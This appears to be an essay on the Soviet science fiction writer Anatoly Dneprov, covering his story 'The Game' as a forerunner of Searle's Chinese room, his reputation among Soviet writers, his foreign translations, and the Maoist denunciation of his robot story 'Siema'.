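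Stanisław Lem agreed with Golovin in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), his book on the future of technology. He wrote that none of the people knew what the sentence meant, because the translation was the work of "the system as a dynamic whole". This did not commit him to saying that the stadium understood Portuguese. As Picha explains in *The Gramophone* (2021), Lem's book also describes a gramophone the size of a planet, with a hundred trillion recorded answers, which selects a reply by the sound of the question alone. Lem thought that an examiner could expose it by telling it a joke and later asking it to summarise the joke, since nobody could record a reply to every turn a conversation might take. He believed that a machine that passed an unlimited test of this kind would be conscious.

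Translating one sentence is far too easy a test by that standard to prove anything. The stadium may well have understood nothing, but Zarubin had no grounds for extending this result to every possible machine.

### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle published a similar argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of Chinese symbols and a set of rules for combining them. People outside hand him stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to hand back more symbols. Sepetyi explains in *Can the Chinese Robot Think?* (2017) that these symbols could be the answers a Chinese speaker would give, though the man doesn't guess that they are answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His critics replied, much as Golovin had, that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the system of man,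 book and rules does.

Searle had a better answer than Zarubin's. He imagined the man memorising the book and the rules and doing all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Zarubin could not say this of 1,400 people who each knew only a fragment. The philosopher David Chalmers responded that the man's brain would then support two minds, one of which understands Chinese without the other knowing. Sepetyi finds this "hugely implausible", and thinks it just as implausible that a mind could arise because mindless parts follow a program. But he accepts that the point applies to the brain as much as to a computer, so he faces the same difficulty as Zarubin. Anyone who uses this reasoning against computers has to explain what makes neurons different.

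Searle also chose a harder task. The man in his room answers questions about a story even when the text does not state the answer, such as whether a customer who stormed out over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. That looks far more like understanding than translating one sentence does. Searle's argument is stronger, although Dneprov had its central idea, and the main objection to it, nineteen years earlier. "The Game" is closer, because of its huge cast, to Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment in which the population of China imitates a brain by radio.

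### What Dneprov himself believed

"Siema" depicts a machine that thinks, while "The Game", from three years later, is an argument that no machine can. Dneprov may have changed his mind, but the dates are the only evidence for that. His articles would be a better guide to his views than his characters are. Some of the articles are in the 1971 collection *Prophets*, but neither hardproblem.ru nor Zhang quotes them, and it isn't clear that any of them deals with machine thought. His bibliography may also be incomplete. The usual lists omit *The Clay God*, a 1969 Moscow collection credited in the Bulgarian edition of "Crabs on the Island". It would shorten the apparent break in his books between 1965 and 1971.

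In "The Game", Zarubin rejects even "the most perfect simulation", which would include Siema as well as the Ural. The two stories would conflict less if "The Game" were only about the computers of its day, because the Ural follows a program that somebody else wrote, while Siema learns, has senses and does experiments. According to Sepetyi, the Russian philosopher Vadim Vasilyev has defended a similar distinction, arguing that a Chinese room with devices for collecting information from outside might have a mind that understands. Sepetyi objects that a programmer could write the same information into the memory from the start. On that view Siema's arms and eye make no difference, because the engineer could have put the same magnetised dots on the sphere himself.

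A better clue is how "The Game" uses Alan Turing's 1950 article on machine intelligence. Picha notes that a Russian translation came out in 1960 under the title "Can a machine think?", and the congress in the story debates almost the same question a year later. Zarubin credits Turing with the idea that one must become a machine to find out whether machines think. Turing discussed this idea but rejected it, because by the same reasoning nobody could know that another person thinks. He suggested that people avoid the problem by a polite convention that everyone thinks. Before Zarubin speaks, Golovin tells the narrator that people have "just politely agreed" that they can all think.

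Dneprov therefore knew Turing's answer and gave it to the character who loses the debate. He may have agreed with Zarubin and wanted to give him a strong opponent, or he may have given the loser the better argument for attentive readers to notice.

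## His standing among Soviet writers and readers abroad

Dneprov was one of many Soviet writers of his time interested in thinking machines. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Russia*, *Znanie–Sila* printed one science fiction story in 1953 and nineteen in 1961. At least two of the nineteen were by Dneprov, as many as the magazine printed that year by the American writer Ray Bradbury. Robots, aliens and time travel, which had been almost impossible to publish under Stalin, had become common subjects, and a clever robot was no longer enough to make a new writer's work stand out.

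### Among the writers of the thaw

Yefremov's *Andromeda*, which started the boom, described an entire communist civilisation of the far future, in radio contact with other worlds through a "Great Ring". Dneprov usually wrote about a single laboratory and a single invention. He came closest to Yefremov in "The Purple Mummy", where people also learn from a distant world by signal. Both men had trained as scientists and expected science to do good under communism.

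The Strugatsky brothers' early careers resembled Dneprov's. Darko Suvin's bibliography in *On the Strugatsky Brothers* (2022) shows that Molodaya Gvardiya published their *Destination: Amaltheia* in 1960, the year it published his first collection. SF Encyclopedia's *Strugatski, Arkady and Boris* records that Boris also had direct experience of computing, from his work as a computer mathematician at Pulkovo observatory. The brothers soon became more interested in power and conscience than in equipment. By the late 1960s, in *The Snail on the Slope*, they barely explained the science, while Dneprov continued to explain how the machines in his stories worked.

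Ilya Varshavsky was closer to Dneprov in subject, since he also wrote short stories about robots, though his were mostly comic. In "Robby" a man receives a self-programming robot as a present, and it becomes an insufferable member of the household, rather like Dneprov's Siema, though it does not take up a scalpel. Varshavsky also wrote a darker cycle of stories about an imaginary state called Donomaga, using an invented foreign country much as Dneprov did.

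In Sever Gansovsky's "A Day of Wrath" (1964), scientists have bred animals that can do higher mathematics but feel no pity, and the animals are eating the local people. The engineer in Dneprov's "Siema" thinks that his machine lacked a brake, whereas Gansovsky asked whether a creature that can only reason is a person at all, and left the reader frightened. American readers could compare the three authors in Delacorte Press' *Path into the Unknown* (1968), which contains "Robby", "A Day of Wrath" and "The Purple Mummy".

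Like Dneprov, the co-authors Mikhail Yemtsev and Yeremey Parnov liked to start from a discovery and follow its effects on society. Their novel *World Soul* (1964), about a catastrophe that scrambles people's identities across the globe, had room to explore consequences that Dneprov normally left to the end of a story.

### How critics ranked him

Rogoz gave the warmest judgement in his preface to Dneprov's *Factorul timp* (January 1962). He thought Dneprov had perhaps the boldest imagination among the younger Soviet writers, though he reserved the word "masterpieces" for Yefremov. He liked the stories' humour and their direct treatment of open scientific questions, but conceded that Dneprov might have exaggerated the inhabitants of the anti-universe in "The Purple Mummy". A preface is partly meant to promote the book, and the Strugatskys had not yet published the books that made their name.

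Later critics rank the Strugatsky brothers well above Dneprov. Suvin places them first in their generation, and SF Encyclopedia calls their work "far and away the most interesting and readable" in Soviet science fiction. The same entry has one sentence on Dneprov, which accurately describes him as a former scientist who imagined the social impact of breakthroughs in cybernetics and biology. It doesn't praise him, though the next sentence calls Varshavsky "talented".

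The proportions are similar in *Neuere Tendenzen der Sowjetischen Science Fiction* (Földeak 1975), a German study of recent trends in the genre. Of its ten chapters on particular authors, six deal with the Strugatskys, two with Yefremov, one with Varshavsky and one with Gennady Gor, a writer of philosophical fantasies. None is about Dneprov. As a short-story writer, he was at a disadvantage in Anatoly Britikov's 1970 history, the standard Soviet one, which is by its title a study of the novel. But this does not explain his absence from Földeak's chapters, because Varshavsky wrote short stories too.

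Suvin thought highly enough of Dneprov to choose three of his stories for *Other Worlds, Other Seas* (1970), his anthology of science fiction from several socialist countries. *Russian and Soviet Science Fiction in English Translation* (Terra and Philmus, 1991) lists all three.

Critics made the obvious complaint about Dneprov, that his ideas are better than his characters, about the whole genre. Rullkötter (1974) drew on roughly 350 novels and stories in *The Depiction of the Hero in Soviet Russian Scientific Fantasy*. He thought critics looked down on this kind of fiction because it focused on technology, aimed its emotions at adolescents and contained too much prophecy. He also objected to authors who put unchanged people in a transformed world, such as Alexander Belyayev, whose space-station dwellers, imagined in 1936, behave exactly like his contemporaries.

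That last objection mostly doesn't apply to Dneprov, since he usually set his stories in or near his own time. The one about technology applies more. In "Factorul timp" the reporter is there to ask questions, and the academician, Breinin, answers with a lecture, though a well-explained one. He chalks three points on a blackboard: nature worked blindly, it had time to try any number of combinations, and it needed to succeed only once for life to begin.

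Breinin is more than a lecturer. He has given himself three weeks to create life in a heated tank while his staff are on holiday, because he doesn't want them to think the old man has gone out of his mind. Dneprov could sketch a person quickly when he wanted to. Oddly, his most vivid character may be Siema, who is touchy, curious and tactless. Her maker is mainly there for her to argue with.

Földeak defends thin characters in science fiction generally. He argues that the hero stands for the human species, so relations between individuals matter less than what makes people human and how they might change. This defence suits "The Game" very well, because its narrator needs no name or history. Anybody could have sat in his place on the grass and passed on the same digits. It is a poor defence of "The Formula for Immortality", which depends on how one young man reacts to learning about his origins.

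Dneprov seems not to have been among the best writers, but several of his ideas were excellent. That may also be why his work did well abroad, since translation is less likely to spoil ideas than style.

### Romanian and English translations

Romanian readers knew Dneprov's work early. Rogoz introduced him in a 1962 booklet as an author they had known for some time, and listed the earlier translations. "Crabs on the Island" had appeared as number 99 of the same series, which had since reached number 171 and was in its eighth year. At that pace, number 99 came out in about 1959, probably within months of the Soviet original. "The Maxwell Equations" and "Mela" had followed, along with "The Pneumatic Hammer", presumably a mistranslation of the title "Electronic Hammer". Another series had printed "The World in Which I Disappeared" as "The World in Which I Died". The 1962 booklet added four more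 stories, including "The Purple Mummy", whose Soviet serialisation had ended only five months earlier.

English translations took longer to appear, and the first ones came from Moscow. Terra and Philmus list eleven of his stories in English. The table gives the main first appearances. Terra and Philmus date the first book to 1960, but other bibliographies give 1961.

| Year | Book or magazine | Story |
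|---|---|---|
| 1961 | *The Heart of the Serpent* (Moscow) | "Siema" |
| 1962 | *Destination: Amaltheia* (Moscow) | "The Maxwell Equations" |
| 1963 | *Soviet Literature* (Moscow) | "Fifth State" |
| 1966 | *Path into the Unknown* (London) | "The Purple Mummy" |
| 1968 | *Soviet Literature*, *The Molecular Café* (both Moscow), *International Science Fiction* | "Crabs on the Island" |
| 1968 | *Last Door to Aiya*, *International Science Fiction* | "The World in Which I Disappeared" |
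| 1968 | *Russian Science Fiction 1968* (New York) | "The Heroic Feat" |
| 1970 | *Other Worlds, Other Seas* (New York) | "Interview with a Traffic Policeman", "The S.T.A.P.L.E. Farm" |
| 1970 | *The Ultimate Threshold* (New York) | "Formula for Immortality", "When Questions Are Asked" |

Soviet state publishers produced the first three items for export, so they show what Moscow wanted foreigners to read but give little evidence of foreign demand. American demand is clearer by 1968. Publishers issued four of his stories in English seven times that year, counting the New York edition of *Path into the Unknown*. "Crabs on the Island" came out under three different titles, probably in three separate translations, and a 1969 anthology reprinted one of them.

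Not all American critics were impressed. The novelist Algis Budrys, reviewing in *Galaxy* in September 1968, compared "The Purple Mummy" to the work of Eando Binder, the joint pen name of the brothers Earl and Otto Binder, who had written for American pulp magazines in the 1930s. Budrys may have meant this with some affection, but it implied that the story was thirty years out of date. The comparison is understandable, since the plot involves a mirror universe and a scientific marvel explained at length. It is less fair to the copying machine, which was well ahead of its time. Dell published the paperback of *Path into the Unknown* that November, with an introduction by the American writer and editor Judith Merril. "The Purple Mummy" filled 29 of its 192 pages.

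Dneprov never had a book of his own in English, as far as the bibliography shows. According to hardproblem.ru, a number of his books have been translated into English, but this presumably refers to the anthologies. In 1977 and 1978 the New York publisher Macmillan issued a volume each by Kir Bulychev and Dmitri Bilenkin, as well as Yemtsev and Parnov's *World Soul*. By then Dneprov was dead, and most of his best stories were already in English.

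### "Siema" in China

The harshest criticism of Dneprov came from the Chinese popular-science magazine *Science Pictorial*, which had serialised "Siema" in its first three issues of 1963, in a translation by Yu Zuyuan and Gu Jingqing. Chinese authors were writing about clever machines at the time, but they took care to say that machines were inferior to living things. Zhang's example is Xiao Jianheng's "A Strange Robot Dog", also of 1963, in which the dog learns from experience and leads lost children home. The boy's uncle, a scientist, then explains that "Machines are still machines" and can never keep up with the bodies of people and animals. Dneprov's engineer makes similar remarks to Siema, but she argues back and generally wins.

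This mattered because of the Marxist doctrine that consciousness comes from labour, which opponents of thinking machines had also cited at the Moscow conference of 1962. According to this doctrine, language and thought grew out of people making tools and working together. In an essay of May 1963, Mao Zedong wrote that correct ideas come only from social practice, by which he meant production, class struggle and scientific experiment. He had also long taught that matter has qualitatively different forms of motion. Wu Yunzeng, a computer scientist at Peking University, applied this to computers in the *People's Daily* in 1965. He argued that a computer's operations are mechanical, while human thought depends on both an advanced nervous system and labour, so even a faster or larger computer would be doing something different in kind from human thought.

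Mao had already taken a side on whether machines could think. In December 1963 China's official news agency circulated an internal report on the Soviet debate about cybernetics, and he wrote comments on it. He used the word "prudent" for those who held that only people can do creative work. He applied the label "reconciliationists" to those who doubted that machines could think but wanted more research on the symbiosis of people and machines, which made even a moderate position somewhat risky.

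In 1966, at the start of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed bourgeois and revisionist influence, *Science Pictorial* denounced "Siema", which it had serialized. The denunciation appeared in the seventh issue that year, under a headline about clearing away the toxins the story had spread. The editors attributed two claims to Dneprov, that "machine is superior to humans" and that "humans will be dominated by machines". They called both claims reactionary, anti-scientific and a violation of Mao's thesis on the relation between people and machines.

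The same year, the philosophy journal *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* printed a letter from a reader, Qin Yongnian, that made the charge more carefully. Qin objected that the robot understands human emotions and can think, although thought is the product of human practice. He called the story a capitalist thing in the coat of popular science. He wrote that such things flourished in capitalist countries and in those ruled by "modern revisionists", the standard Chinese term for the Soviet leadership after the Chinese and Soviet Communist parties split.

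The editors were partly right. Siema does read and reason better than her maker, but no one in the story ends up ruled by machines. Zhang concludes that Chinese critics worried less about robots harming or replacing people than about the threat to the definition of thought. That conclusion fits Qin's letter well but the magazine's statement less well, since the editors explicitly complained about domination.

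The critics of "Siema" might have preferred "The Game", because Professor Zarubin's closing statement about the motion of living matter is very close to the argument in the *People's Daily*. "Siema" poses a harder problem for Mao's doctrine than they admitted. Once the machine has hands, it starts doing experiments, and Mao himself listed experiment among the practices that produce correct ideas. A defender of the doctrine could still reply that Siema experiments alone and takes no part in the social relations of labour.

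### The film, the later books and the rediscovery of "The Game"

The Czech animator Václav Mergl adapted "Crabs on the Island" into a short film, *Krabi*, in 1976, a year after Dneprov's death. Because of the film, a Czech university's database of animated film has an entry on Dneprov. The story suited animation because it has two human characters, one location and many moving machines.

A publisher in Varna brought out a Bulgarian collection of his work, *The Clay God*, in 1985. The usual lists have no new Russian collection between 1972 and 2003, when the Moscow publisher AST issued an 800-page volume, also called *The Clay God*, in a series of Russian science fiction classics. It was twice as long as the largest collection published in his lifetime. AST, a commercial publisher, evidently thought that enough people remembered him or that the series would look incomplete without him.

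Philosophers came across "The Game" by chance. According to hardproblem.ru, Vadim Vasilyev and Dmitry Volkov, of the Moscow Center for Consciousness Studies, were interviewing Alexander Dobrokhotov, a well-known Russian philosopher and historian of culture, when he mentioned an old science fiction story that closely resembled Searle's Chinese room. He could not remember who had written it, but Egor Smirnov recognised the story from Dobrokhotov's description and told Vasilyev. A. Rudenko translated it into English, a Professor Howell and his wife Pamela edited the translation, and the Center published it on 15 June 2018.

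The Center's account probably overstates Smirnov's role when it suggests that without him nobody might ever have identified the story. Lem had named Dneprov and described the experiment in *Summa Technologiae*, available in Russian since 1968 and in English since 2013, and the Bulgarian collection included the story itself. Anybody who looked for it could have found it, but philosophers who wrote about Searle had no reason to search old issues of a Soviet popular-science magazine. The translation made that search unnecessary, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* now describes "The Game" in its article on the Chinese room, among the forerunners of Searle's argument.
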